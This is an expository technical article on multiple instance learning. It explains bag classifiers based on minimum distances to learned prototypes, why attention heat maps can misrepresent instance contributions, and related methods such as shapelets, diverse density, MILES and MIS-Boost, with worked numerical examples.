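# Classifying bags of instances by distance to learned prototypes, and how far the explanations can be trusted

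## Bags of instances and why their classifiers are hard to explain

In multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning, each label belongs to a group of items rather than to a single item. The group is called a bag, and its members are called instances. An instance is a list of numbers (a feature vector) describing one thing, such as a patch of an image or a shape that a molecule can take. A program learns a rule for labelling new bags from many labelled bags, usually marked just "positive" or "negative". The training data don't identify which instance in a bag is responsible for its label.

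People who use such classifiers often want that missing information. A pathologist told that a tissue slide is malignant, for example, will want to know what on the slide led to that answer. In *Learning prototypes for multiple instance learning*, Sivrikaya, Yüksekgönül and Baydoğan (2021) say that only a few methods in the field produce results a person can interpret. They propose a classifier based on comparisons with a handful of reference points called prototypes.

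### Molecules, slides and the standard assumption

The problem got its name in work on drug design. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, introduce it with a locksmith who must work out what shape of key opens a supply room. Each staff member hands over a key chain on which one key works, but won't say which one.

A drug molecule is like the key chain. It works by binding to a pocket in a much larger molecule, and whether it fits depends on its shape. But the drug molecule can take many shapes, because parts of it can rotate about some of its bonds. With n such bonds, we can expect roughly 3^n candidate shapes (about 59,000 for ten bonds), though only a fraction have low enough energy to matter. A test of the compound shows whether the molecule is active, but not which shape was responsible.

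Dietterich and colleagues worked with musk, which a panel of people tests for by smell. They described each shape by 166 numbers, of which 162 are distances from a central point to the molecule's surface along different rays and four give the position of an oxygen atom. Their first data set has 92 molecules with 476 shapes in total, and the second has 102 molecules with 6,598 shapes. Algorithms that ignored the bag structure did very badly. The best algorithm, which tried to identify the shapes responsible for the smell, got 89% of its predictions right on a musk task. Both data sets are still standard benchmarks.

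The rule that Dietterich and colleagues wrote down is now called the standard assumption: one positive instance is enough to make a bag positive, and a bag without any is negative. If each instance x_k in a bag X had a hidden label y_k, equal to 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the label of the bag would be

$$Y = \max_k \, y_k .$$

Raff and Holt (2023) stress in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* that the two labels therefore carry very different amounts of information. A negative label on a bag of 100 instances means that all 100 are negative. A positive label rules out only that one combination of instance labels and leaves 2^100 − 1 others possible. Swapping the words "positive" and "negative" would therefore change the problem.

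Tissue slides are now the main application in the literature. A digitised slide is too large to process whole, so researchers cut it into small patches and treat the slide as a bag of patches. The pathologist's diagnosis serves as the slide's label, so nobody has to spend hours outlining tumours. One breast cancer dataset has 58 images of 896 by 768 pixels, each cut into 672 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. An image is labelled malignant if it contains cancer cells anywhere and benign otherwise, which follows the standard assumption.

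Many bag problems don't fit this assumption. A photograph may count as a beach scene only if it contains both sand and water, so its label depends on more than one instance. Even where the assumption holds, a classifier can violate it, as Raff and Holt found for five prominent neural-network models for bags.

### Three ways to classify a bag

An ordinary classifier expects a list of numbers with a fixed length and order. It can't take a bag directly, because bags differ in size and their instances come in no particular order. Three workarounds are common.

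The most direct approach is to score every instance and then pool the scores. Taking the maximum matches the standard assumption. Taking the mean is riskier, because if scores lie between 0 and 1, one malignant patch among 672 can change the mean by at most about 0.0015. The drawback of the maximum is that only the top-scoring instance affects the output, so only that instance provides a training signal for the bag.

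A second approach defines a distance between whole bags, such as the distance between their closest pair of instances, and labels a new bag by the labels of the nearest training bags. The user gets a list of similar past cases. Sivrikaya and colleagues object that bag-level methods lose information held in the instances.

The remaining approach turns each bag into one vector of fixed length, such as a crude average of its instances, and gives that vector to an ordinary classifier. The literature calls this the embedding approach, but from here on "embedding" has its more common meaning, the list of numbers that a neural network computes for a single instance.

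Instance scoring has a smaller advantage in explainability over the other two methods than its separate score for each patch suggests. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) cites earlier studies which found that such methods label individual instances poorly and disagree with one another about the same instances. This is to be expected when the training data label only whole bags. Suppose that every malignant slide in a collection has a pen mark as well as a tumour. A scorer that responds to the ink and a scorer that responds to the tumour then agree on the label of every bag. The bag labels therefore provide no way to tell the two scorers apart, or to check what an explanation claims about individual instances.

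### From a score to a probability

Whatever vector describes the bag, the simplest classifier to put on top of it is logistic regression. Call the entries of the vector φ_1 to φ_D. Logistic regression multiplies each entry by a learned coefficient β_d and adds everything up into a score,

$$z = \beta_0 + \sum_{d=1}^{D} \beta_d \varphi_d ,$$

and converts the score into a probability that the bag is positive, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to it multiplies the odds of a positive label by e, about 2.7. Training looks for coefficients that make the cross-entropy loss small. For a single bag this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A bag with a score of 2 costs 0.13 if it really is positive and 2.13 if it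 is negative, so confident mistakes dominate the total.

The score is useful for explanation because it is a sum. Each term β_d φ_d raises or lowers the score separately, and the coefficient β_d is the change in the score when φ_d increases by one and all other features stay fixed.

### Attention pooling

The best-known way of building the bag vector comes from Ilse and colleagues. A neural network first turns each instance x_k into an embedding h_k. The bag vector is a weighted average of the K embeddings,

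$$\bar h = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k , \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\}} .$$

The matrix V and the vector w are learned with the rest of the model. The tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1, multiplying by w gives one number per instance, and the exponentials and the division make the weights positive and ensure they sum to one. A variant called gated attention multiplies the tanh term by a second learned factor between 0 and 1, which lets the network represent more complicated relations.

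Because each instance has a weight, a user can display the weights on the slide as a heat map. Ilse and colleagues first tried this on bags of handwritten digits, where a bag is positive if it contains a 9. In one example bag of 13 digits, the network highlighted every 9. On images of colon tissue, where the positive patches were those with epithelial cells, the heat map substantially matched the experts' marks, although the network was trained only on labels for whole images. They write that high weights in a positive bag should ideally go to the instances that are likely to be positive, and they call the weights a "proxy" for instance scores.

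The weights do show how the average was made up, and so which instances counted for most in it. They leave out the direction. Suppose that a linear classifier with coefficients γ sits on top of the bag vector. Its score is then

$$z = \gamma_0 + \gamma^\top \bar h = \gamma_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \, (\gamma^\top h_k) ,$$

and each instance's share of the score is its attention weight times γ^⊤h_k, the score it would get on its own (leaving aside the constant γ_0). *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* makes this point in its 2024 analysis, and the sign of an instance's share comes entirely from the second factor, which an attention map does not display. A calculation with an invented bag of three patches, and γ_0 set to zero, shows how far apart the two can be:

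| Patch | Attention weight | Own score | Share of the bag's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| B | 0.20 | +4.0 | +0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | −5.0 | −0.50 |

The total is 0.37, a probability of 59%. A heat map of the weights would highlight patch A, which contributes next to nothing, and leave C dim, though C is the main evidence against the label. Deleting B and scaling up the other two weights to fill the gap lowers the score to −0.54 and flips the prediction. Deleting A instead raises the score to 1.0, even though A's share was positive, because most of A's weight goes to B. A patch's "contribution" can therefore reasonably mean either its share of the total or the change in the score when it is deleted.

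Attention maps are especially hard to interpret when the prediction is negative. The weights sum to one in every bag, so some patches stand out even on a benign slide, and the map doesn't show whether they are reassuring or suspicious. *xMIL* (2024) includes an example in which the attention map does not explain a negative prediction. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise current methods for emphasising the evidence for the predicted class and giving little insight into the evidence against it. Weights are also hard to compare between bags, since the average weight is 0.077 in a bag of 13 and 0.0015 in a bag of 672.

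If the classifier on top is another neural network, the product in the formula no longer holds. Patches with low attention can then still contribute substantially to the prediction, as *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes.

Heat maps also don't show why a bright patch mattered, only where it is. The feature that mattered, such as the shape of the nuclei, the stain or a fold in the tissue, is encoded in an embedding whose entries have no names. Heat maps don't show how evidence from different regions combines either. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a serious limit when a decision depends on several tissue features together. Researchers still widely use heat maps to validate slide models and to look for new biological markers, although according to *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and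 colleagues, 2026), hardly anyone had investigated whether the maps are valid.

### Readable by construction or explained afterwards

There are two broad responses to this. One is to leave the model unchanged and explain it after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. A researcher can delete patches and see how the prediction changes, as with the three patches above, or search for the smallest change to the input that would flip the prediction, called a counterfactual explanation. Post-hoc explanation works on existing models, but the explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model's output depends on, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of the attention-based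 explanations that most bag models offer.

The alternative is to build a model whose own arithmetic a person can follow. *Additive MIL* makes the bag's score a sum over regions, so a user can compute exactly how much each region raises or lowers it. The result is still a heat map, which does not explain why a region scored high. *SI-MIL* (2023) addresses this by computing the output as a linear function of hand-made tissue descriptors. The descriptors have names a pathologist knows, but they depend on a separate program that finds and classifies cell nuclei, and any mistakes in that program's output pass into the explanation.

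For a model to be readable by construction, its sum must therefore be exact, which is easy to arrange, and the terms must mean what the reader takes them to mean, which is much harder to check.

The prototype-distance classifier of Sivrikaya and colleagues belongs to this second group. It places a small number of prototypes in the space of instances and describes each bag by its distances to them. In the simplest version, each distance is measured from a prototype to the nearest instance in the bag. A logistic regression turns these distances into a score and a probability, and training adjusts the prototypes and the coefficients together. After training, a person can look at each prototype and its coefficient and interpret them as evidence for or against the label. Although all the arithmetic can be inspected, this interpretation may still not describe the classifier correctly.

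## Describing a bag by its minimum distances to prototypes

The prototype-distance classifier turns a bag into a vector in two steps. It measures the distance from every instance in the bag to every prototype, which gives a table with one row per instance and one column per prototype. It then keeps the smallest number in each column. For a bag X with instances x_k and a prototype p_d, the result is the minimum distance

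$$\varphi_d(X) = \min_k \, \mathrm{dist}(x_k, p_d) .$$

With D prototypes, every bag becomes a list of D numbers, which are the features for the logistic regression.

### Two small bags

Suppose that instances are points in the plane and that there are two prototypes, p_1 = (0, 0) and p_2 = (4, 0). Bag A contains the points (0, 1) and (5, 3), and bag B contains (3, 0) and (4, 1). The full table of distances is short:

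| Bag | Instance | Distance to p_1 | Distance to p_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1 | 4.12 |
| A | (5, 3) | 5.83 | 3.16 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| B | (4, 1) | 4.12 | 1 |

The column minimums within each bag are (1, 3.16) for A and (3, 1) for B. A classifier with β_0 = 0, β_1 = −1 and β_2 = 1 gives A a score of 2.16 and B a score of −2, which correspond to probabilities of 90% and 12%.

Reordering the instances only shuffles the rows of the table, so the minima stay the same. Extra instances add rows but no columns. In the second musk data set, bags contain from one to 1,044 shapes. With ten prototypes, the largest bag requires 10,440 distances and the smallest requires ten, but both are reduced to ten numbers. Sivrikaya and colleagues point out that computing time grows only in proportion to the number of instances, prototypes and features.

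Minimum distances discard a lot of information about a bag. Deleting (4, 1) from bag B leaves its vector at (3, 1), because the other point is just as close to p_2. The bag {(0, 3), (4, 1)} also has the vector (3, 1), although each prototype has a different nearest instance. The classifier therefore can't distinguish one instance that lies between two prototypes from two instances that each lie near one of them. It also can't distinguish one close match from fifty. A program can record which instance produced each minimum and show it to the user, but the score does not depend on that record.

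The distance formula in the journal paper leaves out the square root, so it would give (1, 10) for A and (9, 1) for B. The paper also rescales each bag's distances before passing them to the classifier. The calculations below use ordinary distances without rescaling, except where they mention squares.

### Minimum, mean and maximum

The minimum is one of several ways to reduce a column of the table to a single number. Sivrikaya and colleagues also allow the mean and the maximum, but use them inconsistently. Their main formula takes the minimum, while their training pseudocode averages the distances. For their demonstration on handwritten digits, they say they used only the minimum, "for better interpretation".

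The choice of minimum, mean or maximum determines what a small value means. A small minimum means that at least one instance is close to the prototype, a small maximum means that all of them are, and a small mean means that they are close on average. Only the minimum directly measures whether the bag contains any instance like the prototype. For bag A and prototype p_1, the minimum is 1, the mean is 3.42 and the maximum is 5.83, so bag A does contain such an instance, even though its instances are not all close to p_1.

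In a large bag, a single match barely changes the mean distance, and the same problem arises when a classifier averages instance scores. If all 672 patches of an image lie at distance 5 from a tumour prototype and we replace one with an exact match, the minimum drops to 0, the mean drops only to 4.993, and the maximum stays at 5.

With squared distances, the mean equals the squared distance from the prototype to the centre of the bag, plus the spread, which is the average squared distance of the instances from that centre. Bag A has its centre at (2.5, 2), the squared distance from there to p_1 is 10.25, and the spread is 7.25. The sum is 17.5, which is also the average of the squared distances 1 and 34. Instances affect the mean only through the bag's centre and spread, so a user can't infer from it that any particular kind of instance is present.

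The minimum is easiest to interpret, but it isn't always the most accurate. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2013), in *Multiple Instance Learning with Bag Dissimilarities*, tested the three options in a related setting, in which whole training bags serve as the reference points. For each instance in one bag they found the distance to the nearest instance in the other bag, and then took the minimum, mean or maximum of those distances. They built three artificial problems and trained a logistic classifier on each. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random positive bag scores higher than a random negative one, with 50 bags per class:

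| Problem | What distinguishes positive bags | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | One instance in a small central region | 0.986 | 0.796 | 0.503 |
| Distribution | The instances as a whole, whose distribution overlaps with that of negative bags | 0.917 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Multi-concept | An instance in any one of several remote regions | 0.715 | 0.784 | 0.843 |

The Concept problem is the purest case of the standard assumption, and the minimum distance easily outperforms the alternatives on it when there is enough data. With 25 bags per class, the minimum distance had an AUC of only 0.614.

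On one real data set, where each bag is a collection of newsgroup posts and positive bags contain some posts about atheism, the minimum did no better than guessing (0.492), while the mean reached 0.885. Cheplygina and colleagues explain that the posts are described by word frequencies, which put ordinary posts very close together. Nearly every bag contains some ordinary posts, so the closest posts in two bags are almost always ordinary ones. A learned prototype can be located away from these posts, which may avoid the problem. Sivrikaya and colleagues report an AUC of 0.837 for their classifier on this data set, against 0.500 for the minimum distance between bags. But their pseudocode averages distances, so the improvement may come from the averaging instead of the prototypes.

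### Which rules a weighted sum can express

With a single prototype and a negative coefficient, the classifier is easy to describe. The score β_0 + β_1φ_1 is positive exactly when

$$\varphi_1 < \beta_0 / |\beta_1| ,$$

which means that some instance lies within a fixed radius of the prototype. If β_0 = 2 and β_1 = −1, the radius is 2. Auer and Ortner (2005) use the same rule as a building block for classifying images: an image counts as positive if it contains a feature vector close enough to a template. Using squared distances would change nothing here except the number that stands for the radius.

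With two prototypes and two negative coefficients, it is tempting to read the rule as "the bag contains something like p_1 or something like p_2". This is wrong. Put the prototypes ten units apart, and let β_0 = 5 and β_1 = β_2 = −1, so that

$$z = 5 - \varphi_1 - \varphi_2 .$$

A bag whose only instance coincides with p_1 has distances (0, 10). Its score is −5, which gives a probability of less than 1%. A bag with one instance two units from p_1 and another two units from p_2 has distances (2, 2) and a score of +1, which gives a probability of 73%. The first bag scores lower despite matching p_1 exactly, because its distance of 10 from p_2 counts in full.

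Changing the coefficients can't fix this. Consider three bags that each contain one instance, located at p_1, at p_2 and halfway between them. Their distances are (0, 10), (10, 0) and (5, 5). The third pair is the average of the first two, so a linear score gives the halfway bag the average of the other two bags' scores. If the classifier labels the first two bags positive, it must also label the halfway bag positive, though its only instance is five units from either prototype. The classifier therefore can't implement the rule "positive if any instance is within r of p_1 or p_2" for any r below five.

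The rule in the example is closer to an "and". A positive score requires φ_1 + φ_2 < 5, so for each prototype the bag must contain an instance within five units. A bag with only one instance can't satisfy this when the prototypes are ten units apart, because its two distances add up to at least ten. The rule may be sensible for a beach photograph that must show both sand and water. It isn't a strict "and", because a close match to one prototype can compensate for a poor match to the other. For example, a bag with distances (0, 4.9) gets a positive score even though one with distances (2.6, 2.6) doesn't.

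When all the coefficients are negative, adding an instance to a bag can never lower its score, because each minimum distance can only stay the same or fall. The classifier is then consistent with one consequence of the standard assumption, that a positive bag stays positive whatever we add to it. If any coefficient is positive, adding an instance can lower the score.

Squared distances restrict the possible rules further. For a bag with one instance x, the weighted sum of squares is

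$$\sum_d \beta_d \lVert x - p_d \rVert^2 = \Big(\sum_d \beta_d\Big) \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\, x^\top \sum_d \beta_d \, p_d + \text{constant} .$$

The boundary between positive and negative instances is then a single sphere or a flat surface, no matter how many prototypes there are, unless every instance gets the same label. This restriction does not apply to bags with several instances, because different instances can be nearest to different prototypes.

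### Bags that resemble none of the prototypes

A raw distance has no upper limit, and this causes trouble for unusual bags. The minimum distances from a bag to two prototypes can never differ by more than the distance between the prototypes themselves. As a bag moves away from all the prototypes, its distances therefore grow together while the differences between them stay bounded. We can write the score as

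$$z = \beta_0 + \varphi_1 \sum_d \beta_d + \sum_d \beta_d \, (\varphi_d - \varphi_1) .$$

The last sum stays bounded, so once φ_1 is large enough, the sign of Σβ_d decides the label.

With the prototypes (0, 0) and (4, 0) again, and β_0 = 0, β_1 = 1 and β_2 = −0.8, a bag whose only instance is (2, 100) lies about 100 units from both prototypes. Its score is 0.2 × 100, or about 20, which gives a probability of 99.9999998%. Changing β_1 to 0.6 makes the score about −20, which gives the opposite label the same probability. Neither prediction has much to do with what the bag contains. A slide from a scanner with unusual colours could produce a bag like this if the colour change moved every patch far from the prototypes. With squared distances, the first score would be about 2,000.

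If the coefficients sum to zero, the score for ordinary distances stays bounded and depends on the bag's direction from the prototypes.

### Similarities that level off

Both the failed "or" and the confident predictions for distant bags come from using the distance itself. A common alternative is a Gaussian similarity such as

$$s_d(X) = \exp\!\left(-\varphi_d(X)^2 / 4\right) ,$$

which is 1 for an exact match, 0.78 at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 2, 0.02 at distance 4 and practically zero at distance 10. Since the similarity falls as distance rises, the most similar instance is the same one as the nearest instance. Taking the maximum similarity over a bag thus gives the same result as applying the formula to the minimum distance. The coefficients change sign, however. Something that counts in favour of a label when it is present gets a positive coefficient on its similarity and a negative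 one on its distance.

The two bags ranked wrongly above are now in the intended order. Distances of (0, 10) give similarities that add up to 1.00, and distances of (2, 2) give 0.74. With β_0 = −0.8 and both coefficients equal to 1, the perfect match scores 0.20 and the pair of rough matches scores −0.06. The score still only approximates an "or", because a bag that matches one prototype must come within 0.94 units of it to score above zero, while a bag that matches both need only come within 1.91 units of each. A bag far from both prototypes scores β_0 = −0.8, so being further from the training data can't make the classifier increasingly certain.

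Several older bag classifiers work this way. According to the survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), MILES describes each bag by its maximum similarities to selected training instances and classifies the result with a support vector machine, another linear classifier. *PIGMIL* (2016) uses maximum Gaussian similarities to a set of instances assumed to be positive. Under its interpretation, a bag is positive if any of its instances is similar to any instance in the set. This "or" interpretation is reasonable for similarities that level off but not for raw distances.

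The survey also describes an extreme case, CCE, which groups the instances into clusters and then represents a bag by one bit per cluster. The bit is 1 if the bag has at least one instance in that cluster. With bits, a weighted sum can express both rules exactly. For two clusters with coefficients of 1, an intercept of −0.5 gives "or" and an intercept of −1.5 gives "and". The drawback is that an instance just inside a cluster's boundary counts the same as one at its centre.

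Using a similarity that levels off also means choosing how quickly it falls, which is set by the 4 in the formula above. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2014), in *Dissimilarity-based Ensembles for Multiple Instance Learning*, avoid this choice by dropping the Gaussian from MILES and using minimum distances directly. Their earlier paper gives another reason to do this, using the Multi-concept problem. If each remote region contains an instance from only one training bag, the Gaussian similarity to that instance is zero for every other bag, and the feature becomes useless. The raw distance still reflects the fact that positive bags have instances far from everything else. Raw distances can therefore be more informative for the classifier, even where similarities make the sum more natural to interpret.

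### The same classifier for time series

Researchers who classify time series, such as heartbeats or sensor readings, separately arrived at nearly the same classifier. Their prototypes are short patterns called shapelets. *Bake off redux* (2023), a review of the field, describes comparing a shapelet with a longer series by sliding it along the series, measuring its distance to the stretch underneath at each position, and keeping the minimum.

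For example, the series 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0 contains four stretches of length three: (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 0). Their distances to the shapelet (1, 3, 1) are 3.16, 3, 0 and 3. The minimum is 0 because the pattern occurs exactly. If we treat the series as a bag, the four stretches as its instances and the shapelet as a prototype, this is the bag's minimum distance to the prototype. *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform* (2021) also interprets this minimum as an indicator that the pattern is present.

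Suehiro, Hatano and colleagues (2020), in *Theory and Algorithms for Shapelet-based Multiple-Instance Learning*, make the connection explicit and remark that nobody had pointed it out before. A series of length L is a bag of L − ℓ + 1 stretches of length ℓ. A well-known method called Learning Time-Series Shapelets then computes

$$g(X) = \sum_{j} w_j \max_k \left(-\lVert z_j - x_k \rVert\right) ,$$

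where training adjusts both the shapelets z_j and the weights w_j. The largest negative distance is minus the smallest distance, so this is the weighted sum of minimum distances with β_j = −w_j and no intercept. Except for the intercept and the rescaling of each bag's distances, it is the classifier that Sivrikaya and colleagues propose for bags in general.

The fields differ in ways that affect interpretation. Shapelet methods often rescale every stretch to mean zero and variance one before measuring distances, so (1, 3, 1) and (2, 6, 2) count as the same pattern, and "something like this" refers to shape regardless of height. Rescaling a bag's D distances is a separate step that happens after the comparison with the prototypes. Time series also have an order, which the minimum ignores. *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform* notes that most recent methods therefore also record where in the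 series the best match occurred.

Some shapelet methods put a decision tree on top of the distances instead of a linear classifier. A tree can first check whether φ_1 is below a threshold and, if it isn't, check φ_2. That gives an exact "or" from raw distances. The failure of "or" described above therefore comes from the weighted sum, since the minimum distances contain enough information to express the rule.

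### What the generalisation bound covers

Suehiro and colleagues also ask how well classifiers of this type do on new bags. They consider weighted sums

$$g(X) = \sum_j w_j \max_k \, \langle u_j , \Phi(x_k) \rangle , \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1 .$$

Here Φ maps each instance to a vector in a possibly much larger space, and the inner product ⟨u_j, Φ(x_k)⟩ measures how similar the instance is to the shapelet u_j. Similarity functions of this form are called kernels, and the Gaussian is one. A shapelet can be any vector of length at most one in the larger space, but the paper proves that training only needs to search weighted combinations of training instances.

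Their main theorem is a generalisation bound, a limit on the error rate for new bags. It assumes that the training bags are independent draws from the same source as the new ones. With high probability, every classifier of the above form satisfies

$$\text{error on new bags} \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_\rho + O\!\left(\frac{R\sqrt{d^* \log N}}{\rho\sqrt{m}}\right) .$$

The first term, E_ρ, is the share of training bags that the classifier gets wrong or gets right by a margin smaller than ρ. In the second term, m is the number of training bags, N is the number of different instances in them, and R is an upper limit on the length of the vectors Φ(x). The quantity d* measures how many different choices of best-matching instance the shapelets can produce. If the similarity is Gaussian and each shapelet corresponds to a point in the instance space, d* is at most of the order of the number of features.

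The bound doesn't depend on the number of shapelets and holds even for infinitely many. It depends on the number of instances only through its logarithm. Going from the 476 shapes in the first musk data set to the 6,598 in the second would increase the second term by only 19% if nothing else changed. Quadrupling the number of bags would roughly halve that term.

The bound guarantees very little for small data sets. For the first musk data set, which has 92 bags and 166 features, the second term is 3.3 if d* is 166 and R, ρ and the unknown constant hidden in the O are all 1, but an error rate can't exceed 1. The gap between training and test results can also be large. In experiments by Suehiro and colleagues on a set of 200 images, where the task is to recognise foxes, their own classifier got 99.5% of the training bags right but only 64.6% of the test bags.

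The prototype-distance classifier falls outside the theorem for two reasons. First, the theorem requires non-negative weights on similarities, but the classifier's coefficients can have either sign. Replacing the shapelet u_j with −u_j doesn't solve this, because a non-negative weight on −u_j raises a bag's score when some instance is unlike u_j, whereas a negative weight on u_j raises it when no instance is like u_j. Second, negative distance isn't a kernel. If it were an inner product of feature vectors Φ(x), the squared length of each Φ(x) would equal the negative distance from x to itself, which is zero, so every Φ(x) would be the zero vector.

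Suehiro and colleagues write that their bound applies to Learning Time-Series Shapelets. As they print that method's formula, it has weights of either sign on negative distances, which the theorem as stated doesn't cover. The restriction on the weights' signs is probably easy to relax, because the proof relies on a measure of complexity that is the same for a set of functions and for their negatives. Allowing both signs should therefore loosen the bound by only a constant factor, as long as the absolute values of the weights still sum to at most one. Raw distances and the rescaling of each bag's distances would each need a separate argument.

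The theorem's conditions don't seem to reduce accuracy much in practice. Suehiro and colleagues compared their classifier, which uses Gaussian similarities and non-negative weights, with Learning Time-Series Shapelets on 31 time-series data sets and found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.62). The two methods also differ in how they search for shapelets and in the shapelet lengths they allow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussian similarities or the non-negative weights.

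## Choosing or learning the prototypes

The examples so far had prototypes placed by hand. A real program must find them from bag labels, which don't identify the instances that matter. The methods below differ in whether every prototype must be a training instance or can lie anywhere in the space, and in whether they fix the prototypes before fitting the classifier or adjust both together.

### Diverse density: one point near every positive bag

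In *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*, Maron and Lozano-Perez (1998) looked for a single point t that is close to at least one instance from every positive bag and far from every instance in the negative bags. They did this by maximising a measure they called diverse density. Ordinary density is less useful here because it counts instances, which could all come from one large bag.

Their formula treats exp(−‖x − t‖²) as the probability that instance x matches t. A positive bag fits t if at least one of its instances matches, and a negative bag fits if none does. If the matches are independent, this gives

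$$DD(t) = \prod_{X \text{ positive}} \Big[ 1 - \prod_k \big(1 - e^{-\lVert x_k - t \rVert^2}\big) \Big] \; \prod_{X \text{ negative}} \; \prod_k \big(1 - e^{-\lVert x_k - t \rVert^2}\big) .$$

Suppose instances are points on a line and the positive bags are {0, 5} and {0.4, 9}. At t = 0.2, each bag has an instance 0.2 away, so each contributes a factor of 0.96 and the product is 0.92. At t = 5, the first bag has an exact match, but the second contributes a factor of about one ten-millionth.

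Because the formula is a product, a single bag can sharply lower a good candidate's value, so one wrongly labelled bag can cause the right candidate to be missed. A negative bag with an instance at 0.5 would cut the value at t = 0.2 from 0.92 to 0.08. A third positive bag whose nearest instance is three units away would multiply the value by 0.0001.

Maron and Lozano-Perez tested diverse density on bags of 50 random points in a 100-by-100 square. A bag was positive if at least one point fell in a 5-by-5 square in the middle, which happens to about 12% of random bags. With five positive and five negative bags, the peak of the ordinary density was hard to find, but the highest peak of diverse density lay inside the small square. Diverse density also had other large peaks where instances from different positive bags clustered by chance. As the number of bags grows, one of these peaks is less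 likely to be the highest.

To find the highest peak, the algorithm uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves t a little in the direction that raises the density. Gradient ascent can get stuck on a low peak, so the algorithm runs it once from every instance in every positive bag. It also learns a scale for each feature, so that irrelevant features stop counting towards the distance. On the musk data, usually fewer than half of the 166 features kept a non-zero scale.

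A new bag counts as positive if its nearest instance lies within a threshold distance of t. This is the one-prototype rule from the previous section, except that the learned scales stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid.

### DD-SVM and MILES: several prototypes

A single point can't describe every kind of bag. *Image Categorization by Learning and Reasoning with Regions* (Chen and Wang, 2004) gives the example of skiing photographs, which a program can recognise more easily if it looks for snow, people and perhaps a mountain. The paper's method, DD-SVM, keeps many local peaks of diverse density instead of only the highest. Each peak becomes a prototype, and each bag gets one feature per prototype, based on the instance in the bag most similar to that prototype. A support vector machine then classifies the resulting vectors.

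DD-SVM chooses its prototypes before it trains the classifier, so the classifier's errors are never used to improve them. It is also slow, because it runs a separate optimisation starting from every training instance (Fu and Robles-Kelly, 2009, *An Instance Selection Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*).

Chen, Bi and Wang (2006), in *MILES*, dropped the search for peaks. Every training instance x_k becomes a candidate prototype, with the similarity

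$$s_k(X) = \max_j \exp\!\left(-\lVert x_j - x_k \rVert^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

as its feature. The second musk data set then has 6,598 features for only 102 bags, so the classifier must discard most of them. MILES uses a 1-norm support vector machine, which minimises

$$\lambda \sum_k |w_k| + C_1 \sum_{X \text{ positive}} \max(0,\, 1 - z(X)) + C_2 \sum_{X \text{ negative}} \max(0,\, 1 + z(X)) ,$$

where z(X) = b + Σ w_k s_k(X). A bag adds to the loss unless it is on the correct side of zero by a margin of at least one. The constants C_1 and C_2 let the user penalise mistakes on the two classes differently.

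The first term removes candidates by keeping their weights at zero. Raising a weight from zero to a small number ε adds λε to the objective, so the weight stays at zero unless the change reduces the other terms by more than that. A squared penalty would add only λε², which is negligible for small ε, so nearly every candidate would end up with some weight. The whole problem is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints can be written as linear expressions. It always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero weights than training bags, so on the second musk data set at most 102 of the 6,598 candidates need non-zero weights.

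In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues generated bags from five clusters of points and called a bag positive if it contained points from at least two of three specified clusters. This rule violates the standard assumption, since no single instance makes a bag positive. They picked three instances by hand, one near the centre of each of those three clusters, and represented each bag by its similarities to them. A plane then separated the positive bags from the negative ones.

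MILES also divides a bag's score among its instances. It assigns each surviving prototype's term to the instance nearest that prototype, or splits the term equally if several instances tie. An instance that isn't nearest to any surviving prototype gets nothing, and deleting it leaves the score unchanged.

The 1-norm penalty leaves fewer prototypes in the model but doesn't clearly make it more accurate. Foulds and Frank (2008), in *Revisiting Multiple-Instance Learning via Embedded Instance Selection*, replaced it with the usual squared penalty and found a significant loss of accuracy on only one of 15 data sets. They also found that using so many candidates slows training. With the same classifier, MILES took 285 seconds to train on the second musk data set, while a method that simply averages each bag's instances took 3.5 seconds. The two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy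 on any data set.

Fu and Robles-Kelly reduce the number of candidates by allowing one prototype per positive bag, which would mean at most 39 for the second musk data set. They start with the instance in each positive bag that is least like the instances in negative bags. They then train a linear support vector machine, swap each prototype for another instance from the same bag if that improves the objective, and retrain. The process eventually stops because there are finitely many choices and no step makes the objective worse. Here the classifier influences the choice of prototypes, but each prototype must still be a real instance.

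### MIS-Boost: prototypes anywhere in the space

Akbas, Ghanem and Ahuja (2011), in *MIS-Boost*, removed that restriction. They argue that prototypes which can take any value may separate the classes better, so that fewer are needed. Their method adds prototypes one at a time. Each comes with its own small classifier,

$$f_m(X) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \varphi_m(X))}} - 1 ,$$

which turns the bag's minimum distance into a vote between −1 and 1. The label is the sign of the sum of the votes. Since each vote is limited, a bag far from every prototype can't get an arbitrarily large score.

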